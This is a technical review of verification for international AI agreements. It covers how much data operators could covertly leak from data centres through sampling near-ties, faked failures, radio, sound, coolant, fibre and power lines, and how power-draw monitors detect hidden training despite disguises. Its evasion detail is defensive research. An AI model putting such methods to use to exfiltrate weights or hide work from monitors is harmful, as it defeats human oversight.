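Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high. The 2,000 tokens per second come from figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek for chips that only generate answers. Other chips have to process the prompts, and Cankaya's calculation for a complete 256-chip unit gives about 1,500 tokens per second per chip. With that figure and the unrounded 0.086 bits per token, the total is about 26 megabits per second. The estimate also assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator manipulates every answer.

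Assuming that all the answers reach a partner is less of an exaggeration for an operator than for a thief who has broken into a server. The thief might need customer accounts to collect the altered answers, but the operator can copy all the traffic once it has passed the gateway.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary conversations, but an operator could deliberately submit prompts that produce many near ties. They say nobody has yet measured how much this would add. They also assume a trustworthy verification server, complete records and a random choice of answers to check, and they exclude every other side channel.

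Errors in either direction are small compared with the gap. Staying within a total of 5 kb/s at 400 million tokens per second would mean limiting the operator to one hidden bit per 80,000 tokens, which is 8,000 times less than 0.1 bits per token. Meeting Cankaya's guess of 100 b/s for a well-constrained tap would require a further fiftyfold reduction.

### Looking for a pattern across many answers

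A verifier can accept individual differences and still become suspicious if there are too many. This matters because false alarms on single tokens would be very common. The 0.5% result has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so replaying every token from the 200,000-chip cluster would produce 40,000 false alarms per second.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) developed a test that adds up evidence over many answers. They first measured how often honest answers differ from their replay. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so simply counting affected answers would reveal very little. The test also considers how close the competing tokens were. Rounding can easily change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but a difference where one token was clearly ahead is much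 harder to explain.

The test sets seven thresholds for how far ahead the expected token was. For each threshold, the verifier uses honest answers to estimate an upper limit $q$ on the fraction of answers with a difference at least that large. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each new answer by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier chooses the weight $\lambda$ from earlier answers only. If the operator is honest, the score does not grow on average, however long the monitoring lasts. The verifier averages the seven scores and raises an alarm at 200. Allowing for errors in the estimates of $q$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

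The results depend on whether the cheater knows the seed. Without it, a cheater can't tell which token the replay will produce, and it often changes tokens where there was no close tie. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated such a cheater sending 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The test caught it in every trial, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

A cheater that knows the seed can restrict its changes to close ties. The table shows how often the test caught this cheater within 250 answers, at three rates for each model. None of the honest trials raised a false alarm.

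| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their honest answers contained more large differences, which made cheating easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

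On the 200,000-chip cluster, the undetected 0.030 bits per token would be about 12 megabits per second. Even the lowest rate tested would give 2.7 megabits per second, more than 500 times a limit of 5 kilobits per second. A real verifier could do better than these trials because it would see far more than 250 answers and could estimate the honest rates from more than the 125 used here. But a cheater that stayed within the honest rates would still go undetected.

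The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with the 0.1-bit figure. Rinberg and colleagues had proposed a rule that labels individual tokens as dangerous, but they didn't say how many should trigger an alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, they falsely flagged every honest trial that they compared with the cheater without the seed, and missed that cheater every time. The 0.1-bit figure limits what acceptable tokens can carry, and a verifier can't enforce that limit without a workable alarm rule.

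Keeping the seed from the operator would help, since the cheater without it was so easy to catch. But the operator's own servers normally choose the tokens, so a separate, isolated device would have to choose them instead.

### Making the computation exactly repeatable

The more complete solution is to remove the differences, so that a verifier can require a replay to match every token and the operator can no longer hide anything in a near tie. Software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of how many requests it handles, makes exact replay possible on a given type of chip. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek released such software in 2026 for a large commercial model and reported little loss of speed.

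Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still have to tolerate some differences, because companies use several types of chip and customised software. In their tests, mixing two generations of Nvidia chips made honest results more varied and small deviations harder to detect. An agreement could instead require the operator to record its exact software, settings and groups of requests. The verifier would then replay the work on identical hardware, or on a program that imitates that hardware exactly. So far researchers have imitated only individual parts of a chip this precisely, not a whole model-serving system.

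Exact replay also does not show who chose the seeds. An operator that picks its own can generate an answer several times and send the version that encodes the data it wants to leak, and every version would pass. Generating each answer twice on average lets it send one bit per answer. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the 200,000-chip cluster could leak about 200 kb/s this way while producing half its normal output. The seeds therefore need to come from the same joint coin flips as the header values, and the operator should not be able to discard an answer and ask for another seed.

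Cankaya and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the gateway helps choose each token. The servers would send it the scores of about 50 candidates, and the gateway would add enough random noise to the scores to hide the rounding differences, then pick a token. This would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute a token. It would need about 400 kilobytes per second of bandwidth for each chip, or 640 gigabits per second for the whole cluster, roughly as much as the site's outgoing traffic. Nobody has tested whether the noise would noticeably worsen the answers.

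Cryptographic proofs can avoid the rounding problem by using whole numbers, but they are still very slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* reports one run for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in which a single inference took about 13.9 hours even though the proof covered only 5 of 163 parts of the computation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

### Faked failures

The point where an answer breaks off can also carry a message. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the stopping point encodes $\log_2 8{,}000 \approx 13$ bits. The operator can blame a broken chip, and replay can't disprove that claim because the tokens that did arrive are correct.

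To estimate how often this could happen without arousing suspicion, Cankaya and colleagues use the failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3, about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have

$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 24}{50{,}000} = 96$$

failures a day. At 13 bits each, they could carry about 1,250 bits a day, or less than 0.02 b/s. A thousand-token answer would take two weeks to send.

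They call this a worst case, but the operator could also choose which chip appears to fail. With 200,000 chips, that choice adds at most 18 bits per failure, if the partner can tell the chips apart. The total would still be about 3,000 bits a day.

The more important uncertainty is how many failures a verifier would accept. Cankaya and colleagues found no data on failure rates for chips serving customers, and software errors and lost connections also interrupt answers. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the cluster would send about 400,000 answers per second. If the verifier accepted one interrupted answer in 1,000, the operator could send about 4 kb/s. An agreement would therefore need a strict limit on interrupted answers, which the verifier could enforce using the recorded traffic. The gateway could also interrupt some answers at random, so the partner couldn't tell which interruptions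 were deliberate.

### What the gateway leaves open

Replay can't check the diagnostic data that operators send out, such as chip temperatures and fan speeds. The gateway hashes these reports, but a hash doesn't show whether they are true. If all 200,000 chips reported a temperature once a minute and the operator could choose the last digit freely, the reports could carry about 11 kb/s of hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues would limit such data by rule, which is easy to enforce because the traffic is recorded.

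Incoming prompts and images can still carry instructions for hidden work. A gateway could rewrite prompts without changing their meaning, or add faint noise to images, but this might make the answers worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave this idea to future research.

The gateway also can't reveal hidden work whose results stay in the building. An operator could secretly train a model and store it for use after the agreement ends.

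The leak rates for headers, packet timing and failures are calculated, and no hardware test has yet checked them. The software simulation can't show how much leakage real lasers, clocks and network cards would add. Cankaya and colleagues say that a first hardware test could be small, with one server answering requests, one gateway built from reprogrammable chips, and one server to replay the work. They also want security specialists to attack the design, because the gateway is useful only if it is the only way data can leave the building.

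## Blocking physical channels that go around the device

A radio transmitter hidden in a server could send data out of the building without using the fibre that the gateway guards. A program could do the same, more slowly, by varying how much power the chips draw. MIRI's survey assumes the operator can build special hardware and hide it where even a trained inspector would probably miss it. It proposes equipment that a verifier could add to an existing data centre to limit total leakage to a few kilobits per second, which is too slow for synchronous training across the boundary.

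### How much a noisy channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

- $C$ is the capacity in bits per second.
- $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz, meaning the width of the range of frequencies that the signal uses. It limits how quickly a sender can change the signal.
- $S$ is the power of the signal at the receiver, and $N$ is the power of the noise there. Their ratio determines how many signal levels the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits.

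Engineers usually state the ratio in decibels (dB), as $10 \log_{10}(S/N)$. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB means the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, 0 dB means they are equal, and −20 dB means the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal. A signal weaker than the noise can still carry data if the receiver averages over a long time, but the data rate is low.

Suppose a verifier wants to hold a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s. With equal signal and noise, the band could carry 1 Gb/s. Solving the formula for the ratio gives

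$$\frac{S}{N} = 2^{1{,}000/10^9} - 1 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about −62 dB. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. If the verifier can tolerate 5 kb/s, −55 dB is enough.

The verifier can lower the ratio by weakening the signal or by adding noise. MIRI combines the two in one limit:

$$C \le B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{aP}{J}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the strongest signal the operator can send without detection, $a$ is the fraction of it that gets through the barriers, and $J$ is the power of the verifier's noise.

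Shielding alone may not be enough against a deliberate transmitter. Some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency shielding specification, weaken radio signals by 100 dB. If a hidden transmitter inside one emits a milliwatt across a 1 GHz band, $10^{-13}$ watts escape. The thermal noise in any receiver at room temperature is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$ watts over that band, so the signal is only 16 dB weaker than the noise and could carry about 36 Mb/s. This is a worst case, since a real receiver would catch only part of the signal and add noise of its own. But the verifier would still need to reduce the signal relative to the noise by up to another 46 dB, through added noise, distance or a limit on what the operator can transmit unnoticed.

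The verifier can add noise and still check for weak signals that the noise might help the operator hide, because it controls both the noise source and the sensor. It can briefly switch the noise off at times the operator can't predict, or it can give the sensor the exact noise signal to subtract while the noise continues. MIRI cites a demonstration with ordinary radios in which subtraction removed 39 dB of noise.

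The combined limit is too optimistic for a receiver hidden elsewhere in the building. MIRI's design puts the noise transmitters inside the enclosure, so the walls weaken the noise as well as the signal. A receiver in a neighbouring unit still faces that unit's own noise at full strength, but one elsewhere in the building would get signal and noise weakened by the same factor. The walls would lower its signal-to-noise ratio only once the escaping noise had fallen below the background. If the sensor misses a signal 39 dB below the verifier's noise, such a receiver could collect about 180 kb/s over a 1 GHz band. Placing noise sources outside the enclosure would prevent this but fill the building with radio interference. MIRI does not examine whether jamming is legal, though it suggests that the enclosure might help with legality by keeping the noise inside.

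### Radio and magnetic fields

The fastest radio channel that MIRI found for unmodified computers used only memory chips. In *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020), an unprivileged program sent up to 300,000 b/s at very close range, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. Through 15 cm of concrete the rate was 100,000 b/s, and an ordinary metal computer case limited the range to about 3 metres. Concrete walls are therefore inadequate, but these figures don't measure how much a modern rack would leak, because AI servers use a newer generation of memory.

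Thin metal stops such signals very well. At the frequencies of that experiment, every 7 micrometres of mild steel weaken a signal by about 9 dB, and a one-millimetre sheet is about 140 times that thick. Almost all the leakage would therefore come through doors, seams and the many openings an AI rack needs for air, water and cables.

MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each eight-rack unit, with metal sheets between the racks too. Air, water and cables would pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The enclosure needs at least five closed faces, and metal sheets under the racks might replace a complete floor. This is much less than the usual standard, NSA 94-106, which requires shielding on all six sides, along with special doors, filters and treated openings, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. MIRI gives no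 measured attenuation for its cheaper enclosure and relies on the added noise to compensate for the weaker shielding.

Slow magnetic fields, however, pass through metal. The data sheet for ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012) lists magnetic shielding of 100 dB at 200 kHz but only 20 dB at 1 kHz. MIRI leaves magnetic channels undefended, arguing that their low frequencies keep the data rate low.

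Experiments so far support this for single machines. *ODINI* (2018) applied the Shannon–Hartley formula to measured signals from ordinary computers and found a capacity of 300 b/s close to the machine, falling to 30 b/s at 1.5 metres. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) reached more than 133 b/s with three consumer graphics chips, and its signal also escaped a Faraday cage. A receiver probably couldn't separate the signals of all 576 chips in a unit, because the fields of neighbouring chips overlap and fade quickly with distance. If it could, 133 b/s per chip would total about 77 kb/s.

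But a low frequency doesn't guarantee a rate below the kilobit limit. By the same formula, a signal only 1 kHz wide can carry about 13 kb/s if it arrives 40 dB above the noise. The special-purpose coils that MIRI cites sent only 100 b/s through a millimetre of aluminium, but a verifier would still want to measure how much a larger hidden coil could send through the actual enclosure.

### Sound in air and in solid material

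Ultrasound, which is too high-pitched to hear, can carry a lot of data. In a 2017 experiment that MIRI cites, Jiang and Wright used purpose-built transmitters to send 800 kb/s over 0.7 metres of air and 180 kb/s over 6 metres.

The band they used was 345 kHz wide, so by the Shannon–Hartley formula a verifier could limit the channel to 1 kb/s by keeping the signal 27 dB below the noise, which is far easier than the 62 dB needed for radio. The enclosure that blocks radio also blocks most of the sound, because sound passes very poorly between air and steel. MIRI calculates a loss of about 88 dB through one metal panel. Each right-angle bend in an opening adds only 15 to 25 dB, so the air vents are the weak points, and the vents of neighbouring enclosures shouldn't face each other.

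Listening between bursts of noise also works especially well for ultrasound, because sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, compared with about 3 nanoseconds for radio, so the electronics can be much slower. An ultrasonic transmitter is hard to hide from an inspector because it has to be exposed to the air to work and AI servers have no legitimate use for one.

Solid metal carries much more data. Lawry and colleagues (2013) sent 17.37 Mb/s through 63.5 mm of steel, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent 2 Mb/s through 50 mm of aluminium. Pereira and colleagues (2023) reached only 19.2 kb/s through two thin steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them. All three teams pressed their devices onto clean, flat surfaces with a gel that improves contact. A transmitter hidden in a server would rarely have such a good path.

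The countermeasure is to leave air between the racks and place them on mounts that absorb vibration. MIRI calls this defence trivial, which is surely true of the air gap. But the mounts still connect each rack to the floor, and the survey has no measurement of how much ultrasound would pass through them. The survey also proposes a tempered glass plate under each rack, which would shatter if someone drilled up from below.

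### Cooling water

Cooling pipes connect the racks to each other and to the rest of the building, and their water can carry both sound and electrical signals. The evidence that sound can carry data is weaker for water than for solid metal. Chakraborty and colleagues sent 4 Mb/s through a layer of water between two layers of steel, but the signal went across the layers, not along a pipe.

The only evidence on electrical signals is an order-of-magnitude calculation by MIRI, which nobody has checked in a laboratory. MIRI considers a column of treated coolant 2 metres long and 1 cm² in cross-section. Its resistance is about 20 million ohms, and stray electrical effects limit the bandwidth to about 100 kHz. Thermal noise would be about 200 microvolts, so a 10-millivolt signal would be 34 dB stronger. MIRI puts the capacity at about 1.5 Mb/s, although these inputs give 1.1 Mb/s. The difference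 hardly matters because both figures are hundreds of times the tolerated rate.

To block both signals, MIRI proposes a water tank inside the enclosure, into which the coolant falls through open air. The air gap interrupts sound in the water, and connecting the tank's water electrically to the enclosure drains away any electrical signal. If the tank were made of transparent plastic, inspectors could also see a cable or optical fibre hidden in the coolant line. The falling water loses its pressure, so the cooling system would need another pump, and the coolant would be exposed to air. An operator might reasonably want this design tested before risking $4 million racks on it.

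### Extra light in optical fibre

An optical fibre can carry more data than any other channel here, and because it is thinner than a millimetre, an operator could hide one inside almost any solid object that crosses the boundary. Finding such a fibre requires inspection. Declared fibres can also leak data through polarisation or through extra light at a wavelength that the verifier's tap doesn't measure.

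An optical fibre can also leak data by picking up vibrations. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment at one end of a fibre sends laser pulses into it and detects vibrations along its length from the light that scatters back. This works over kilometres, so somebody outside the building could detect the vibrations of a device touching the fibre inside. Commercial equipment can detect vibrations up to 50 kHz. MIRI infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB from an experiment with a loudspeaker 2 metres away, which would give a capacity of about 415 kb/s. Direct contact would avoid about 30 dB of loss in the air and raise the capacity to about 910 kb/s. MIRI expects that purpose-built hardware could reach megabits per second.

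Both problems have the same solution, which the secure gateway already applies to the links it guards. At the enclosure wall, the verifier's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light from its own laser. The converter stops light from an outside sensing device and unusual wavelengths from inside.

The cost depends on how many fibres cross the wall. If a unit only answers requests, a handful of transceivers at a few hundred dollars each would be enough. If it takes part in training with other units, it needs hundreds. Where that is too expensive, MIRI suggests one sensitive detector that switches at random between many fibres. The verifier would not disclose the detector's sensitivity, so the operator could not be sure that a faint signal would go undetected.

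### Power cables

Power cables are harder to secure than any of the other paths because the verifier can't cut off the power they carry. Household power-line modems send several megabits per second over ordinary wiring. An operator could also send data without a modem, as Guri and colleagues did when they sent 1 kb/s through a power line using only software that varied the load on a computer's processor.

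A power-line filter can block high-frequency signals while letting the 50 or 60 Hz supply through. But if it cuts off too close to the supply frequency, it wastes power, so it has to pass everything up to at least ten times that frequency. Commercial filters made for emission security typically pass signals in the kilohertz range.

MIRI considers a filter that passes 10 kHz. With equal signal and noise, each cable has a capacity of $10{,}000 \times \log_2 2$, or 10 kb/s, which comes to 640 kb/s for the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit. If the signal is 20 dB stronger than the noise, the total rises to 4.3 Mb/s. With filters alone, the total capacity is therefore more than a hundred times the kilobit limit.

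The next table extends the calculation to lower ratios, and to a building with 100,000 chips in 174 such units.

| Signal relative to noise | One cable | One unit, 64 cables | Building, 11,136 cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 dB | 67 kb/s | 4.3 Mb/s | 740 Mb/s |
| 0 dB | 10 kb/s | 640 kb/s | 110 Mb/s |
| −20 dB | 144 b/s | 9.2 kb/s | 1.6 Mb/s |
| −30 dB | 14 b/s | 920 b/s | 160 kb/s |
| −45 dB | 0.5 b/s | 29 b/s | 5 kb/s |

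The totals assume that the operator can listen to each cable separately, before the cables join a common supply. Beyond that point, the signals mix and the capacity falls. But the operator would have many chances to listen close to the racks inside its own building.

MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable and having a sensor subtract it. It expects this to reduce the channel's capacity to tens of bits per second per cable, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about −20 to −30 dB. This reduction would bring one unit near or below the limit, but not the whole building.

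A radio transmission from a server rack at an unusual frequency is suspicious in itself, but chips change their power draw all the time during legitimate work. A sensor can't treat every change in power as a violation, so the operator can send a strong signal. If a program varies the load on one cable by 1 kilowatt, noise 30 dB stronger has 1,000 times the signal power, which takes about 32 times the current. The device would have to vary the current by as much as a 32-kilowatt load would. Added noise seems practical against small, fast signals from a hidden modem, but not against large, slow changes in the chips' own consumption.

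For those changes, it might be better to store energy between the racks and the supply, so that the outside cable delivers nearly constant power whatever the chips are doing. A verifier that also uses power draw as evidence would then have to place its meters on the chips' side of the storage. MIRI gives no cost estimate for such equipment.

### What the retrofit would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts for one eight-rack unit cost about $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, this is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware inside. Parts for 174 units would cost $6 million to $26 million.

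The steel adds little to the cost, at some $310 to $445 for about 68 square metres of sheet before cutting and assembly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now make to order and largely by hand. The lower end of MIRI's range comes from adding up the prices of a filter's main components and doubling the total to cover assembly and testing. It assumes that factories would produce filters for AI data centres worldwide, a scale of production nobody has yet reached.

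The estimate covers only parts, so it leaves out the guards and inspectors the design depends on, and the cost of having racks out of service during installation. Dismantling ten racks to look for hidden hardware could also destroy up to $40 million of equipment, more than all the parts for the building would cost. Training across units would add the expense of hundreds of optical transceivers per unit. MIRI says these would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers, and even 1% would be $320,000, over twice the top of the range.

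The estimate is based on three weeks of reading, without a prototype, and MIRI labels it work in progress. The survey's author, Cankaya, is more cautious in a later working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He still considers a kilobit limit much more achievable than zero leakage, but lists cheap power filters, mass-produced enclosures and noise with simultaneous listening as open research questions. The listening technique needs a hardware demonstration, which Cankaya thinks electrical engineers could carry out with ordinary electronics.

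If time is short, MIRI would start with radio emissions from standard components and with power cables, because an operator can exploit both without installing hidden hardware. This order makes sense, although it means tackling the least certain and probably most expensive part of the design early.

### How established practice compares

Governments have dealt with this kind of leakage for decades under the code name TEMPEST. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that a receiver outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its stray radio emissions, which intelligence agencies already knew.

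*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this experience to AI companies that want to protect their models from the most capable states. The preliminary draft builds on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly classified material. The protected area must have a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding, sound insulation, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless equipment. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielding that meets NSA 94-106.

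Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare and warn that companies can't add them at short notice. This conflicts with MIRI's hope for a quick retrofit. Government experience also suggests slow progress. According to the Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026), a January 2025 memorandum gave existing secure facilities in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, which is the weaker of the two standards. *In Compliance Magazine* explains that ICD 705 often relies on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, and that meeting it does not by itself secure a room against radio leakage.

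A company protecting its own secrets must not leak even a short encryption key, whereas MIRI accepts leakage of several kilobits per second. Cankaya argues that existing products, which allow almost no leakage, are stricter than needed and too slow to produce for use across whole data centres. A cheaper design that allows more leakage is reasonable for this purpose.

Verification is harder in another respect. TEMPEST equipment mostly blocks accidental emissions, in buildings whose owners want the shielding to work. Under an AI agreement, the owner might transmit on purpose and would benefit from a badly closed door. An enclosure could pass a standard shielding test and still let a deliberate transmitter send megabits per second, as the one-milliwatt transmitter example shows. A verifier therefore can't accept a TEMPEST certificate alone as proof of a leak rate.

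Building from scratch would avoid many of the compromises. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special-purpose sites with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, which RAND says engineers could build today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which suggests few commercial operators would accept them for ordinary business.

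### Is the list of channels complete?

MIRI claims that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that a verifier can cover all of them. It calls this a strong claim and invites readers to find gaps.

The independent classification in *xLED* (2017) gives MIRI's survey some support. It groups the channels that researchers have used to get data out of isolated computers as electromagnetic, acoustic, thermal or optical. MIRI's survey includes all four and adds conduction through cables and water, and physical access. The survey treats heat, like magnetism, as too slow to need a defence. This is convincing for heat, because outgoing coolant would carry about 10 b/s if its temperature could change once a second and a sensor could distinguish 1,000 levels.

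The list is weaker on the objects that cross the boundary. MIRI names five electrical conductors: power cables, metal pipes, the coolant, the racks' metal walls and the enclosure itself. It would isolate the last two by keeping the racks from touching the enclosure. But each rack needs a protective earth wire for electrical safety, and that wire can also carry a signal. The list also omits alarm wiring and fire-suppression pipes, whereas Thiergart and colleagues include fire suppression among the openings that builders have to secure.

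Existing building rules show how detailed such a list has to be. A specification for US defence buildings, published by WBDG, requires every metal conduit that carries electrical wiring through a TEMPEST shield to have a non-metallic section at least 150 mm long, within 50 mm of the shield's outer face. Without this gap, the conduit could carry information out of the room even if the cable inside it were perfectly filtered.

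## Using power draw to tell what kind of work is running

The power cables, which are hard to filter, also carry evidence that a verifier can use, because training and inference draw power differently. Four studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier could tell the two apart, even when the operator disguises the training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead examines how much hidden computation a power reading could miss.

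### Why training has a rhythm

A chip that trains a model repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, it runs the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. Power draw dips briefly during the update, probably because the update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded such cycles in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and found that power also fell whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model.

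Large training runs add a much stronger pattern. After the backward pass the chips exchange gradients, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains that all the chips therefore change phase together, computing near full power and then dropping towards idle while they communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle and power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that power across the data centre swung by tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

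Inference also has phases, and a chip draws more power while it reads a prompt (prefill) than while it generates the answer token by token (decode). Servers usually add and remove requests continuously, which blurs the phases together. But when Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests started and finished together, and the same pattern of power draw repeated with each new group.

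Power level alone is a poor guide to the kind of work running. Wang and colleagues found that heavier work raises power only until the chip reaches its limit, after which the work takes longer. All four studies therefore rely on how the signal changes over time.

### The four studies

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but compared the current only with recordings of declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole building.

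| Study | Sensor | Data | Method | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip counters, 1 reading per second | 1,404 runs on 9 types of Nvidia chip | Classifier | 98.2% accuracy | The operator's software could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings per second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised traces from one H200 | Classifier | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | One chip, and no token generation |
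| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 readings per second | 23.4 hours from one H200 | Signature check | Caught all 188 scored hidden episodes | One small model, and disguises that did not adapt |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter, 20 readings per second | Simulated traces | Rhythm tracking | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes | No measurements from a real building |

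### Readings from the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used labelled examples to train a classifier to recognise AI training from nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly without access to the operator's code, data or models, but it mislabelled 3.1% of non-training windows as training. At that error rate, 100,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine evidence from many windows and chips before acting on it.

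The timing of the signal matters because inference can use a chip as intensively as training does. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training set-ups on one chip and found that 101 did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises for training and then retrained the classifier on them. A classifier that had examples of a disguise detected it every time. To estimate how well it would detect a new disguise, they left each of the 20 families of disguises out of the classifier's training data in turn. The average detection rate was at least 90% for 15 families, but only 42.6% for the hardest. That disguise mixed small model updates with a lot of inference, and its designers had studied the classifier's inner workings. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

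The operator's software reads the counters, so it could report invented values or replay readings from permitted work while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings, signs them and runs approved monitoring software. Ansari's review found that trustworthy on-chip metering of this kind still needs research.

An external meter can detect some activity that the counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters' readings on one desktop computer with those from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work but 180 to 230 watts under several disguises, because the disguises kept the main processor busy.

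### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the magnetic field around a cable. The verifier can own such a probe, and the operator's software cannot alter its readings. They recorded 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work on one H200, five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training.

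The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Nearly all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6% when the sampling rate was cut to 38,000 readings per second. A slower probe produces less data to store and may reveal less about the operator's models.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of training for three of the four. Mixing inference with updates to a small fraction of the weights was again the hardest to detect, at 48% to 88% depending on the model. The update took up only about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds, and hardly affected its average properties. Adding a rule to flag the brief dip in current raised detection to at least 98%. They calibrated the rule to cause no extra false alarms on one set of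 recordings, but it did cause some on others.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the models for which a slowdown was reported. An operator might accept that for an important secret project.

The inference recordings contain only prompt processing. This makes the test demanding in one way, because prompt processing resembles the forward pass of training. But the recordings leave out token generation, which takes up most of the time in an ordinary answer.

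### Comparing the signal with declared work

A classifier has to recognise training in any form, including disguises nobody has recorded yet. A signature check learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. To evade it, an operator has to make hidden training resemble the particular work it declared.

Kimpson recorded a chip processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle, and treated these as declared work. Kimpson then trained an algorithm called an isolation forest on the recordings to score how unusual each new five-second window was. An alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

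Kimpson then hid 192 training episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. Four recordings ended too early to score, and the check caught the other 188 episodes with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 of those 188, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The check also flagged every window in three runs where training and inference shared the chip.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day.

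A classifier trained on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the same 28 minutes. Classifiers did much worse when Kimpson trained them on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings instead. One trained only on the ordinary recordings missed every window of a hidden run. Another, trained on both the ordinary and disguised recordings, caught that run but labelled all declared prompt processing as training. The two teams used different equipment, which may explain part of this result.

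An alarm from a classifier means that the work looks like training, while an alarm from a signature check means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's signature check, for example, was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. Signature checks therefore suit an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work, but are less useful where operators may run anything except training.

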